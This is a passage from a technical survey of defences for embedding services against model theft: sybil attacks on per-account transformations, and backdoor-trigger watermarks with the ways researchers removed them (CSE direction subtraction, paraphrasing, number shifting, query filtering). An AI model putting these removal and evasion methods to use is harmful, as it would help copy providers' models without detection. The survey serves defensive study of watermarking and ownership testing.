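| 4 × 25,000 | B4B | 33.98 | 21.21 |
| 5 × 20,000 | B4B | 32.65 | 29.63 |
| 6 × 16,700 | B4B | 26.62 | 24.32 |

All the sybil attacks did far worse than the undefended attack, but the noise appears to account for nearly all of the drop in the two-account case. A single account with 50,000 queries, which needs no alignment, scored 35.7% against B4B, compared with 65.2% without a defense. Adding a second account with another 50,000 queries raised the score by 3.8 points, while the same increase in queries without a defense raised it by 2.9. If the accounts' different coordinates had been a serious obstacle, the extra queries should have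 helped less against B4B than they did without a defense.

The same comparison on DINO, the other encoder, is more compatible with an effect. A second account added 3.5 points, about half of the 7.2 that the extra queries added without a defense. Noise in the second account's embeddings could also explain the smaller gain.

The six-account result is harder to interpret. Each account sent only a third as many queries as in the two-account attack, so it should have filled fewer buckets and received less noise, yet the copy's CIFAR10 accuracy was 13 points lower. Alignment errors may be responsible. The attacker also had fewer new images to train on, about 40,000 compared with 80,000 in the two-account attack, because each account used 10,000 queries for alignment. On house numbers, the best copy came from five accounts, so accuracy didn't fall steadily as the number of accounts grew.

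Dubiński and colleagues conclude that sybil attacks become impractical, because ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would have none left after alignment. This conclusion depends on how many queries the attacker spends on alignment. With 4,098 per account, twice the algebraic minimum, six accounts would have about 75,000 queries left for new images. The attacker can also train on the first account's embeddings of the shared images used for alignment.

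Two experiments would separate the effect of the transformations from that of the noise. One would train a copy on outputs from several accounts with different transformations but no noise, and the other would keep the noise but give every account the same transformation. A later attack by Xiao and colleagues reportedly gets past both B4B's transformations and its noise, which suggests that the transformations are not a lasting obstacle.

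An attacker might skip alignment by training one surrogate with a separate final layer for each account. The shared part of the network would learn features common to all accounts, and each final layer would map those features to one account's coordinates. This should work best if each account receives a random sample of the same query set. If one account received only animals and another only buildings, the shared part could learn different coordinates for each subject. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this.

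### Translation without shared inputs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the embedding spaces of two text encoders can be aligned even when their vectors come from entirely different texts. Its method, vec2vec, needs a collection of vectors from each encoder. One set of networks translates vectors between the spaces, while another is trained to distinguish the translations from real vectors in the target space. Training also penalizes translations that change the similarities between vectors or that don't recover the original vector when translated back.

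The researchers trained vec2vec on a million vectors from each encoder and tested it on all 20 ordered pairs of five text encoders. Depending on the pair, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases. The method was less reliable with CLIP, where the rate ranged from almost zero to 72%. It also needed a lot of data. For one pair, the rate fell from 81% to 1% when the number of vectors from the source encoder was cut from 50,000 to 10,000.

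*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results with a nearly orthogonal linear map, which is close to a rotation. The method groups each collection into 20 clusters, measures the similarities between the cluster centers, and pairs clusters across the collections so that these similarities match as closely as possible. The pairs give a rough rotation, which the method refines by repeatedly matching each rotated vector with its nearest neighbors in the other space. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, it found the correct match in 96% to 100% of cases and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The clustering step is somewhat fragile, so Dar repeats it 30 times and combines the results. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), which applies the method to brain recordings, also generates several candidate rotations because the result depends on how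 the clustering starts.

Two accounts on the same service should be easier to align than two different encoders. If the provider only rotates the embeddings, the similarity between any two inputs is the same in both accounts, whereas different encoders agree only approximately. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Dar tested this case, so this is a prediction.

For a general affine transformation, the attacker could first *whiten* each account's vectors by subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If both accounts received similar inputs, the remaining difference would be approximately a rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that averages and covariances can't identify that rotation, but that pairs of vectors for the same input generally can if there are as many pairs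 as the embedding has dimensions. Without pairs, the attacker would have to use finer structure, such as the positions of clusters.

A sybil attacker has little reason to do this, because sharing a few thousand queries between accounts costs cents. Dar's method needs about 26,000 varied vectors per account, which could fill many more of B4B's buckets than 2,049 shared queries would. The method also relies on the two collections covering similar material, so it would suit an attacker who splits queries at random but not one who gives each account a different narrow topic.

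Unpaired translation is more useful to someone who has obtained another customer's stored vectors without the documents, the situation Jha and colleagues had in mind. Per-account coordinates would stop this person from comparing the stolen vectors directly with embeddings from their own account, but unpaired translation might remove that obstacle. The researchers translated embeddings of corporate emails and extracted some information about as many as 80% of the emails, although the reconstructed texts were imperfect.

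The same technique could produce a rough substitute for the provider's encoder without querying it. The attacker would embed new texts with a public encoder and translate the results into the stolen vectors' coordinates. The attacker might then be able to search a stolen index, but the translation can't add information that the public encoder failed to capture. An attacker who wanted the quality of a better commercial encoder would still have to train a copy on that encoder's embeddings.

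## Watermarks hidden in the embeddings a service returns

A watermark helps a provider detect copies of its encoder, whereas noise, coverage limits and per-account coordinates are meant to prevent a customer from making a useful copy. The provider alters a few of the embeddings it sells so that any model trained on them learns a behavior the provider can test for later. This leaves the encoder itself unchanged, unlike schemes that train a watermark into its weights.

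These watermarks are based on *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker makes a model behave normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) turned this into a defense called EmbMarker in *Are You Copying My Model?*, and describe it as the first protection of its kind for text-embedding services. When a customer's text contains certain words, the service moves the embedding toward a secret vector. A copy trained on these embeddings learns to do the same.

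### Trigger words and a target vector

The provider has a secret list of trigger words and a secret *target vector*. To choose the triggers, Peng and colleagues counted word frequencies in 1.8 million samples of WikiText, a general collection of text, and drew 20 words at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%. The target vector can be the embedding of any text the provider keeps secret.

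The trigger words have to be moderately common because the attacker, not the provider, chooses the query texts. Peng and colleagues tried an older backdoor method, RedAlarm, which uses one rare token as its trigger. The watermark didn't reliably transfer to the copies, probably because the token hardly appeared in the attacker's texts. Very common words would transfer the watermark to every copy but would also alter a large share of honest customers' embeddings.

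Let *z* be the encoder's embedding of a text and *t* the target vector, both of length 1. If the text contains *k* different trigger words, the service returns

$$z' = \frac{(1-Q)\,z+Q\,t}{\lVert(1-Q)\,z+Q\,t\rVert},\qquad Q=\frac{\min(k,m)}{m}$$

The weight *Q* rises with the number of distinct trigger words in the text until it reaches 1 at *m* triggers. Peng and colleagues set *m* to 4.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with *z* = (0.6, 0.8) and *t* = (1, 0). For two triggers, *Q* is 0.5 and the mixture is (0.8, 0.4). Its length is 0.894, so dividing by that gives (0.89, 0.45). The other cases work the same way:

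| Triggers in the text | *Q* | Embedding returned | Similarity to *z* | Similarity to *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If a text contains four triggers, the service returns the target vector instead of the text's own embedding. This was rare in the short texts that Peng and colleagues used. Most affected texts contained a single trigger, and their embeddings changed only slightly.

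### Testing a suspect service

If a rival starts selling suspiciously similar embeddings, the provider can buy some to test whether the rival copied its model. It writes one set of texts made of four trigger words each and another made of four ordinary words each. It sends both sets to the rival and computes the cosine similarity between each returned embedding and the target vector. The trigger texts should be closer to the target vector than the ordinary texts are if the rival's encoder learned from the watermarked embeddings, and there should be little difference if it didn't.

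One measure is the gap between the two average similarities. Peng and colleagues also report the gap in squared distance, but for vectors of length 1 this is always −2 times the similarity gap, so it adds no evidence.

To judge whether a gap could be chance, they use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. Let *F<sub>b</sub>(x)* be the share of trigger texts with a similarity of at most *x*, and *F<sub>n</sub>(x)* the same share for the plain texts. The test finds the largest difference between the two:

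$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_b(x)-F_n(x)\rvert$$

*D* is 1 if every trigger text is closer to the target vector than every plain text, and near 0 if the two sets are thoroughly mixed. The test converts *D* into a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. With ten texts of each kind, there are 184,756 equally likely ways to order the two kinds by similarity, and two of them separate the kinds completely. Complete separation therefore has a p-value of about 1 in 92,000. With five texts of each kind, it would be 1 in 126, so the provider needs more than a few texts.

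A thief can spoil this comparison by shuffling the numbers in each of the copy's embeddings in the same way, because the provider's target vector is still in the original order. In Peng and colleagues' modified test, the provider has the suspect service embed the secret target text and uses the result as *t*. This test still works after shuffling or any rotation, because both preserve the similarities among the suspect's own vectors. The provider can also use it on a service whose embeddings have a different number of dimensions from its own.

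### What the copies inherited

Peng and colleagues added the watermark to embeddings from an older OpenAI encoder, then simulated an attack by training BERT with two extra layers to reproduce the watermarked embeddings, using squared error as the loss. They did this on four datasets: SST2 (film-review sentences labeled by sentiment), MIND and AG News (news sorted by topic), and Enron Spam (emails).

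To check whether the watermark harms customers, they trained a classifier on the service's embeddings with and without it. To check whether the watermark can be detected in a copy, they compared a copy trained on watermarked embeddings with one trained on clean embeddings. Each result below is an average of five runs. Accuracies are in percent, and the gap is the average similarity to the target vector for trigger texts minus that for plain texts.

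| Dataset | Customer's accuracy, clean → watermarked | Gap, clean copy | Gap, watermarked copy | p-value, clean copy | p-value, watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.76 → 93.55 | −0.001 | 0.041 | > 0.34 | < 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| MIND | 77.30 → 77.29 | −0.008 | 0.046 | > 0.08 | < 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| AG News | 93.74 → 93.66 | 0.007 | 0.129 | > 0.03 | < 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Enron Spam | 94.74 → 94.78 | −0.002 | 0.062 | > 0.03 | < 10<sup>−6</sup> |

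Customers lost at most about 0.2 points of accuracy, and every watermarked copy had a p-value far below 0.005, the threshold Peng and colleagues chose for an accusation.

The copies reproduced the watermark only weakly. For a text of four triggers, the service would return the target vector, a similarity of 1, while the copies raised the similarity by only 0.04 to 0.13. The test can detect this shift because it is consistent. The test also works when no text in the attacker's query set contains four triggers, because the copy learns a small shift from each trigger word and these shifts add up.

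Other groups have reproduced the result, though its strength varied. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same gaps on three of the datasets, but a p-value on SST2 below 10<sup>−3</sup> instead of 10<sup>−5</sup>. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of 0.097 on SST2, more than twice the original figure. The size of the attacker's model also made some difference. In Peng and colleagues' tests on SST2, a copy with 29 million weights had a gap of only 0.017, though its p-value was still below 0.0003.

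Shuffled copies also failed the modified test, with gaps between 0.025 and 0.086.

### What a false accusation would mean

A p-value of 0.001 means that chance alone would produce such a difference 0.1% of the time. It is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on how many innocent services the provider tests. Suppose the provider tests 100 services, one of which is a copy. With a threshold of 0.05, it would accuse the copy and, on average, about five of the 99 innocent services, so most of its accusations would be wrong. With Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005, it would accuse about 0.5 innocent services on average.

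Researchers don't agree on the threshold. Wang, Wu and colleagues require a p-value below 0.001, but *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) accepts anything below 0.05. The looser threshold might have flagged two of the four clean copies in the table as watermarked, because their p-values are reported only as above 0.03.

The test compares how close trigger texts and plain texts are to the target vector, but these distances can differ even in an encoder that wasn't copied from the service. If several triggers happen to be medical words and the target text describes a hospital, any competent encoder will place them close together. A stricter threshold doesn't remove this problem, because the difference is real and sending more texts only makes the p-value smaller.

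Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, found false positives when they rebuilt RegionMarker, which uses regions of the embedding space as triggers instead of words. They applied its test to copies trained on embeddings without a watermark, and the p-value was below 0.006 on Enron and below 10<sup>−10</sup> on both news datasets. They worked from the published description and were proposing a competing method, so the original code might do better. But the result shows that a test can be wrong even when its p-value is very small.

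The experiments on EmbMarker give little evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag an honest rival. Their "innocent" models were copies of the same OpenAI encoder, trained on its embeddings without the watermark. In a real dispute, the innocent company would have trained its own encoder on its own data, and the similarities between words in that encoder might be quite different. A provider could run its test on a dozen public encoders before using a watermark, and replace any triggers or target text that gave a false alarm.

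The accuser may also be dishonest. A provider that chose its secrets after seeing a rival's embeddings could keep trying new trigger lists until one passed, which would take about 200 attempts at a threshold of 0.005. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore assume that the accuser must register its evidence with a secure timestamp before the suspect model exists. Even with this requirement, their false claims on classifiers succeeded under every scheme they tested, because they registered inputs designed to fool many models in the same way. Some of these claims were on the model behind Amazon's image service Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same weakness in tests that compare models' outputs.

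The equivalent trick for EmbMarker would be to register football words as triggers and a match report as the target text. Nearly every good encoder would then look like a copy. A judge could expose this by running the same test on unrelated encoders.

Even a correct positive result proves only that the suspect trained a model on watermarked embeddings, not how the suspect got them. If the embeddings that Cohere published for researchers had carried a watermark, the test would flag anyone who trained a model on them, even someone who had never opened a Cohere account.

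### Five demands that conflict

According to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025), a watermark should leave the embeddings as useful as before, go unnoticed by the attacker, carry over to any copy of the model, withstand attempts to remove it, and identify copies reliably without flagging models that weren't copied. Improving one of these properties usually weakens another.

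EmbMarker's settings must let the watermark pass into copies while keeping it harmless and hidden. With few triggers, the attacker's data contains too few altered embeddings for the copy to learn the watermark, but with many, the altered embeddings become easy to pick out. When Peng and colleagues set *m* to 1, a single trigger was enough to replace an embedding with the target vector, and classification accuracy fell. When they made *m* large, most altered embeddings moved so little that the watermark was harder to detect in copies. The best settings depend on the attacker's texts, which the provider doesn't know in advance.

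The accuracy figures probably understate the harm to some customers, because the test texts were short. Suppose each trigger appears in 0.75% of short passages, and a customer embeds a report as long as 100 of them. If the words were spread evenly, each trigger would have a 53% chance (1 − 0.9925<sup>100</sup>) of appearing in the report, which would contain about ten of the 20 triggers. EmbMarker would return the target vector for almost every document of that length, so a search engine couldn't tell them apart. Real words cluster, so the effect would be smaller, but a provider would still have to raise *m* for long texts. Peng and colleagues tested only classification, where a few ruined embeddings barely change the score, whereas in search each one makes a document impossible to find.

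A watermark that a copied model can learn is hard to hide, because the model learns it from a regularity that an attacker can also look for. Peng and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found the altered ones mixed in with the rest. But an attacker can use stronger methods than visual inspection, and Shetty and colleagues soon used such methods to remove the watermark.

Adding more target vectors makes removal harder but false accusations more likely. In Shetty and colleagues' version, the provider tests each vector separately and accuses a service if any vector matches. With five vectors and a p-value threshold of 0.05 for each, an innocent service would fail at least one test 23% of the time if the tests were independent. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that p-values gave false alarms when they used many vectors, and suggest also checking the size of the similarity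 gap. A provider could also divide the threshold by the number of vectors, but it would then miss weaker copies.

### Who can be tested

To run the test, the provider needs embeddings from the suspected thief. Peng and colleagues assume that the thief opens a rival embedding service, where the provider can buy a few hundred embeddings for almost nothing. But the rival may be watching for test queries, and Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Essence to Defense* that handcrafted triggers are easy to detect and filter. Customers don't usually send four unrelated words in a row, so a rival could recognize such a query and return an embedding that doesn't reveal the watermark. The provider could hide its triggers in natural sentences, but the other words would add variation to the embeddings, so it would need more queries.

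Using the watermark as evidence also weakens it, because the provider may have to reveal the trigger words and target vector to convince a court. Anyone who knows the vector can subtract its direction from stored embeddings before training a copy on them. When Shetty and colleagues did this, the watermark test did not flag the copies on any of the four datasets. The provider would then need new secrets for future embeddings and could not protect those it had already sold.

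Many thieves would never face the watermark test. A company that copied an encoder to avoid fees, or to keep its documents on its own machines, has no reason to show anyone the copy's embeddings. If it runs a public search engine on the copy, outsiders see only ranked results, and the provider can't compute a similarity from those. The provider could publish pages full of triggers and check whether they rank unusually high for the target text, but nobody has shown that this gives usable evidence. An attacker who uses the copy only to prepare adversarial examples, or to reconstruct text from stolen embeddings, exposes even less.

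## How embedding watermarks are removed and what newer designs change

EmbMarker mixes the same secret target vector into every embedding whose text contains a trigger word. The provider's test depends on this regularity, but a thief can also use it to clean the embeddings before training a copy on them. Since 2024, researchers have published several ways to remove such watermarks and a series of designs meant to survive removal.

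### Why a shared direction can be subtracted

Let *z* be a text's original embedding and *t* the target vector, both of length 1. For a text with triggers, the service returns a rescaled version of (1 − *Q*)*z* + *Qt*. Suppose the attacker knows *t* and subtracts from every vector *v* its component along *t*, which is (*v*·*t*)*t*. This turns *t* itself into zero, so

$$(1-Q)\,z+Q\,t\;\longrightarrow\;(1-Q)\,\big(z-(z\cdot t)\,t\big)$$

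Rescaling to length 1 removes the factor 1 − *Q*. The result is exactly what the attacker would get from the unmarked embedding, unless *Q* was 1, which leaves nothing of *z*. The attacker doesn't need to know which texts contained triggers, and loses only one direction out of the 1,536 in OpenAI's older embeddings.

To remove the watermark, an outsider first has to find the target vector *t*. Two marked embeddings are more similar than their texts' meanings would explain, because both contain some of *t*. Shetty and colleagues look for such pairs by comparing the similarities between the service's embeddings with those from a public encoder. Their attack, CSE (clustering, selection and elimination), then subtracts the main directions that the suspicious embeddings share. A combination of these directions matched *t* with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

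The table shows how cleaning the embeddings affects EmbMarker. Accuracy is measured with a classifier trained on the embeddings before and after cleaning, so it evaluates the data the attacker uses to train the copy. The gap and the p-value come from the ownership test on the copy.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.1 → 90.5 | 0.036 → 0.010 | < 10<sup>−3</sup> → > 0.04 |
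| MIND | 77.2 → 75.5 | 0.047 → 0.006 | < 10<sup>−6</sup> → > 0.21 |
| AG News | 93.5 → 92.9 | 0.128 → 0.003 | < 10<sup>−9</sup> → > 0.22 |
| Enron Spam | 94.6 → 95.6 | 0.059 → 0.006 | < 10<sup>−6</sup> → > 0.62 |

The attack subtracts 50 directions because the attacker can't tell which combination of them is the target. Some of the others carry meaning, so subtracting them can remove useful information. When the attack was applied to embeddings that never had a watermark, accuracy on the SST2 film reviews fell from 93.4% to 87.0%, though it changed by less than 2.5 points on the other datasets.

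Removing too few directions can make the watermark easier to detect. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed only one, EmbMarker's gap on SST2 rose from 0.097 to 0.852. OpenAI's older encoder gives nearly all texts similar vectors, which hides much of the watermark. In one of the group's measurements, ordinary texts had a similarity of 0.83 to the target and trigger texts 0.94. Removing the direction common to all texts lowered these to 0.06 and 0.72, so the trigger texts stood out far more. With 50 directions removed, the test failed to detect EmbMarker's copies on three of the four datasets.

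### Rewriting texts to lose the trigger words

An attacker can reword a sentence to remove a trigger word while keeping its meaning. If "budget" is a trigger, "the film had a small budget" gets a marked embedding, while "the film cost little to make" gets an unmarked one that is about as useful. The attacker requests embeddings for several rewrites of each text and trains on their average. In EmbMarker, a single trigger gives the target vector a weight of 0.25, so if only one rewrite in five keeps the trigger, the target's weight in the average falls to about 0.05.

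Shetty found that paraphrasing evaded both EmbMarker and its successor WARDEN in most of the setups tested. Yang and colleagues found that rewriting hid WARDEN's watermark on SST2 and MIND but never on AG News. They suggest this is because the AG News texts are longer, so some triggers survive and the rewrites may even introduce new ones. Li and colleagues list average lengths consistent with this explanation, 236 for AG News and 54 for SST2. However, Wang and Wu's group attributes the 236 figure to Enron Spam instead. If length is the reason, rewriting should work less well on the passages and reports that search customers embed.

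*Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) describes semantic perturbation, another attack on the same weakness. EmbMarker and WARDEN watermark an embedding based on whether the text contains a few certain words, regardless of the text's meaning.

### WARDEN: several target vectors

Shetty and colleagues proposed WARDEN in the same paper as CSE. It divides the trigger words into *R* groups, each with its own target vector *w<sub>r</sub>*, and returns

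$$z'=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_r\lambda_r\big)\,z+\sum_r\lambda_r\,w_r\Big)$$

"Norm" means rescaling to length 1, and *λ<sub>r</sub>* grows with the number of triggers from group *r*. The share of marked texts stays the same, because the provider only splits up the existing trigger list. An attacker now has to remove every target, because the provider needs only one to survive.

The removal has to be almost perfect to work. Chen, Liang and colleagues cite figures for how closely CSE's directions reproduced the targets. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.990 with two targets and 0.953 with five. At a similarity of *c*, the part of the target outside the removed directions is √(1 − *c*²) times the target's length, so it rises from 14% of that length with two targets to 30% with five. Making the targets perpendicular to one another strengthened detection further.

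More thorough cleaning can still defeat WARDEN, but with a greater loss of accuracy. WARDEN's triggers are still words, so rewriting the input text weakens it, as it does EmbMarker.

### WET: a secret transformation of every embedding

WET, which Shetty developed with two colleagues, has no triggers. The service multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix *T*, and a copy learns to return the transformed vectors. To test a suspect, the provider multiplies its output *s(x)* by the pseudoinverse *T*<sup>+</sup>, which undoes the transformation, and compares the result with its own original embedding:

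$$\cos\big(T^{+}s(x),\,z(x)\big)$$

The similarity is high for a copy and should be low for an unrelated encoder. Rewriting a text doesn't help the attacker, because the service transforms the rewritten text's embedding too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the similarity gap was 0.85 to 0.90 without an attack and about as large after rewriting. The CSE attack reduced it to between 0.18 and 0.29, which was still easy to detect.

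WET's test works only if the numbers in the suspect's vectors are in their original order. When Yang and colleagues moved every number 100 places along, the test failed on all four datasets. Cutting the vectors from 1,536 numbers to 1,024 made the test impossible, because the vectors no longer fit the matrix. A provider might undo a simple shift by matching up numbers that vary together, but the attacker could apply a random rotation instead. Like the rotated copies discussed earlier, the resulting vectors would work just as well for search and classification.

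WET also changes the embeddings that honest customers receive. Chen and Liang's group measured an average cosine similarity of about zero between the original and transformed embeddings, and Li and colleagues measured 0.27 to 0.29. Classification accuracy hardly changed. But as with B4B's per-account matrices, search results would stay the same only if *T* were close to a rotation. A customer with an existing index would also have to embed every document again.

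### ESpeW: different positions in each embedding

ESpeW, by Wang and Wu's group, again uses trigger words and a single target but changes only a fifth of the numbers in a marked embedding. It replaces the numbers closest to zero with the target's numbers at the same positions. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), an embedding is (0.7, 0.1, −0.5, 0.5), and the service replaces one number in four. The service changes the second number to 0.5 and then rescales the vector. In another embedding, the number closest to zero might be the fourth, so the service would replace that one instead.

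Because the positions differ, marked embeddings have less in common for CSE to find. In the group's own tests, ESpeW remained detectable on all four datasets when CSE removed 1, 50, 100 or 1,000 directions. Removing 1,000 also badly damaged the embeddings, cutting SST2 accuracy to 73.6%. The watermark also survived when the attacker randomly blanked out up to about 70% of the numbers during training.

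Averaged over many texts, the replaced numbers still shift the embeddings toward the target, although Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that marked embeddings share no common component. The ownership test works only because of this shift. An attacker who learned the target could subtract its direction from every embedding, as before. The group shows that a leaked target doesn't reveal which embeddings carry the watermark, but this attack doesn't require that information.

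ESpeW works only if the share of replaced numbers is neither too low nor too high. At 5%, the p-value was 0.34, and detection became reliable from about 15%. At high shares, CSE can remove the watermark again because the marked embeddings resemble the target too closely. This probably explains why Li and colleagues found, contrary to the original results, that CSE defeated ESpeW on three of the four datasets. They replaced 50% of the numbers, compared with the original 20%.

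Finding the smallest numbers also takes time. With NV-Embed-v2, which produces 4,096 numbers per embedding, it added 3.8 seconds to the 13.8 seconds needed to embed 2,000 texts. Choosing positions at random took less than 0.1 seconds and made the watermark easier to detect, but changed the embeddings slightly more. The provider has to derive the random choice from the embedding itself, or an attacker could expose the watermark by sending the same text twice.

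### RegionMarker: regions of meaning as triggers

A rewritten sentence usually has an embedding close to the original's. RegionMarker, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2025, therefore uses the embedding's position as the trigger. It compresses the embedding to four numbers with a secret projection and divides the resulting space into 16 regions, using the same kind of hashing as B4B. About a fifth of the regions carry a watermark, each with its own target vector, which gets a weight of 0.2.

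The watermark stayed detectable on all four datasets after rewriting, CSE, shifting and shortening, by the group's criterion of a p-value below 0.05. It also carried over to copies ranging from a BERT model with 29 million weights to a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. Using several targets was important, because CSE defeated the version with one shared target on SST2.

That criterion is lenient because the provider keeps the smallest p-value from several regions. As with WARDEN's several targets, this makes false accusations more likely. With three independent tests, the false accusation rate is about 14%. Yang and colleagues report the p-value only as below 0.05 for SST2 after CSE and below 0.02 for Enron Spam after shortening, so these results might not meet the 0.001 threshold that Wang and Wu's group uses.

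Regions also introduce a bias that word triggers mostly avoid. Texts from one region tend to share a subject, which may be close to the target's in any good encoder. This would explain the false alarms that Chen and Liang's group found when they rebuilt RegionMarker. Li and colleagues independently found the same bias when they gave the marked regions of their own design a single fixed target. Copies trained on clean embeddings had p-values below 0.01 on all four datasets. On SST2 and Enron Spam, the texts from marked regions were farther from the target rather than closer, so a one-sided test for closeness would have avoided those two false alarms.

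### SemMark: a separate watermark for each meaning

SemMark, a December 2025 design by Li and colleagues, deals with this bias by giving every embedding its own target. A small secret network maps each embedding to a watermark vector, and training pushes the similarity between the two toward 0.5 wherever the embedding lies. Similar texts get similar watermarks, so a copy can learn the pattern. The service adds watermarks in 32 of 64 regions and gives them slightly more weight in unusual embeddings, where a change is harder to notice. On copies trained without the watermark, the gap was within 0.001 of zero on every dataset.

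The provider can test a suspected copy with ordinary sentences, whereas EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW need strings of trigger words. Li and colleagues simulated a rival that trains a detector for odd queries and answers them with random embeddings. The rival's detector caught at least 98% of the test queries for EmbMarker and WARDEN, and the provider failed to detect any of the three trigger-word watermarks.

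Such a filter would also harm the rival's customers. Based on the reported precision and recall, it would have returned random embeddings for about 1% of ordinary texts in AG News, 12% in MIND, 27% in SST2 and 68% in Enron Spam, so a rival selling embeddings to companies that process short emails couldn't use it.

The filter also distorted SemMark's own result on Enron Spam. The gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.001 with 500 test texts and was negative with 100 to 300, but the p-values were still low enough to count as successful detection. A negative gap is in the wrong direction to be evidence of copying and may only mean that the filter blocked different shares of the two groups of texts.

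The test in which the attacker shortens the vectors to remove the watermark raises a similar doubt. To compare vectors of different lengths, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map from the suspect's embeddings to the provider's watermarked ones. That map could itself introduce some of the watermark, even for an innocent suspect. The gap on SST2 did grow, from 0.037 to 0.056, when the attacker shortened the vectors. Passing an innocent encoder's embeddings through the same fitted map would show whether the map introduces the watermark.

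### GeoMark: one target, far from its triggers

GeoMark, the 2026 design by Chen, Liang and colleagues, again uses a single target vector *w*, the embedding of an ordinary text. The provider chooses five anchor texts as far as possible from the target and from one another. For the 4% of texts closest to each anchor, the service returns the watermarked embedding Norm(*z* + 0.4*w*).

This placement reduces the risk of false alarms. Texts near the anchors start out farther from the target than other texts, so an encoder trained without the watermark should usually produce a negative gap. In tests on copies trained without it, the gap was between −0.027 and 0.001, and no p-value was below 0.38. With randomly chosen anchors, some individual runs had p-values below 0.05.

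The marked embeddings come from distant parts of the space, which makes their shared direction harder to isolate. On Enron Spam, enlarging each neighborhood from 0.5% to 2% of the texts lowered the similarity between the real target and CSE's reconstruction from 0.979 to 0.958, and the test worked again. But the shared direction still exists, and the experiments covered only one strength of CSE.

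### The designs under the same attacks

Chen, Liang and colleagues provide the best-matched comparison, running WARDEN, WET, ESpeW and GeoMark on the same four datasets with the same OpenAI encoder and BERT copy. Each cell gives the number of datasets on which the test detected the copy at a p-value below 0.05, then the average classification accuracy in percent. Average accuracy was 89.8% without a watermark or an attack.

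| Attack | WARDEN | WET | ESpeW | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4; 89.8 | 4; 89.4 | 4; 89.6 | 4; 89.7 |
| CSE, 50 directions | 3; 88.3 | 4; 87.1 | 4; 87.8 | 4; 87.9 |
| Rewriting by translation | 4; 89.0 | 4; 89.0 | 3; 88.8 | 4; 89.0 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 3; 88.9 | 4; 88.9 | 3; 89.0 | 4; 89.0 |
| Shifting the numbers | 4; 89.6 | 0; 89.5 | 4; 89.8 | 4; 89.8 |
| Keeping 1,024 numbers | 4; 89.4 | 0; – | 4; 89.4 | 4; 89.5 |

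On average, none of the attacks lowers the stolen model's performance much. CSE lowers it the most, by up to about two points, mainly on SST2. GeoMark is the only watermark detected in every case, but it is the group's own design. Its weakest p-value, on SST2 after translation, is reported only as below 0.002.

Four other groups tested WARDEN and got conflicting results, so a single comparison settles little. All four attacked the same OpenAI encoder with CSE and removed 50 directions. Wang and Wu's group used five targets, and detection failed on all four datasets. Li and colleagues used four targets, and detection succeeded on all four datasets by their threshold of 0.05. With two targets, detection failed on AG News and Enron Spam for Yang and colleagues, but only on MIND for Chen and Liang's group. The number of targets doesn't explain this pattern, so differences in implementation or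 random variation between runs probably matter as much as the design.

Two sets of detection figures for ESpeW appear to be the same measurements rather than independent tests. Yang and colleagues' figures, both without an attack and after CSE, match those of Wang and Wu's group to the last digit.

### One old encoder and four classification sets

Each new design has performed well mainly against the attacks its inventors knew about. WARDEN was designed to resist CSE but proved vulnerable to rewriting. WET, designed to resist rewriting, failed when an attacker shifted the numbers in the embeddings. Wang, Wu and colleagues did include an attack tailored to their watermark. GeoMark's comparison leaves out the query filter that Li and colleagues had introduced, and SemMark's leaves out rewriting, although each design should cope well with the attack left out of its comparison. GeoMark and SemMark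 have not been tested side by side.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and data. All five groups used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 in their main experiments, and none tested its successor, text-embedding-3-large. Wang and Wu's group also tried two strong open encoders, NV-Embed-v2 and Stella, and detected ESpeW in copies of both after CSE, but only on Enron Spam. Li and colleagues ran newer open encoders only to measure speed. Almost all of this work concerns text, though the 2023 design VLP-Marker extends trigger watermarks to models that handle both images and text.

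Nor did any of the five groups measure search. A watermark that leaves classification intact could still reorder results. Suppose a document near one of GeoMark's anchors has a similarity of 0.75 to a query, the target has a similarity of 0.72 to the query, and the document and target have a similarity of 0.70 to each other. Adding the watermark raises the document's score to

$$\frac{0.75+0.4\times0.72}{\sqrt{1+0.4^2+2\times0.4\times0.70}}\approx0.79$$

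and moves it ahead of an unmarked document that scores 0.78. The inputs are invented, but high similarities between unrelated texts are typical of the encoder in these experiments. An nDCG@10 test on a few BEIR datasets would show how often such changes happen.

The false-positive studies have the same limitation as EmbMarker's, because their innocent models are also copies of the OpenAI encoder rather than independently built models.

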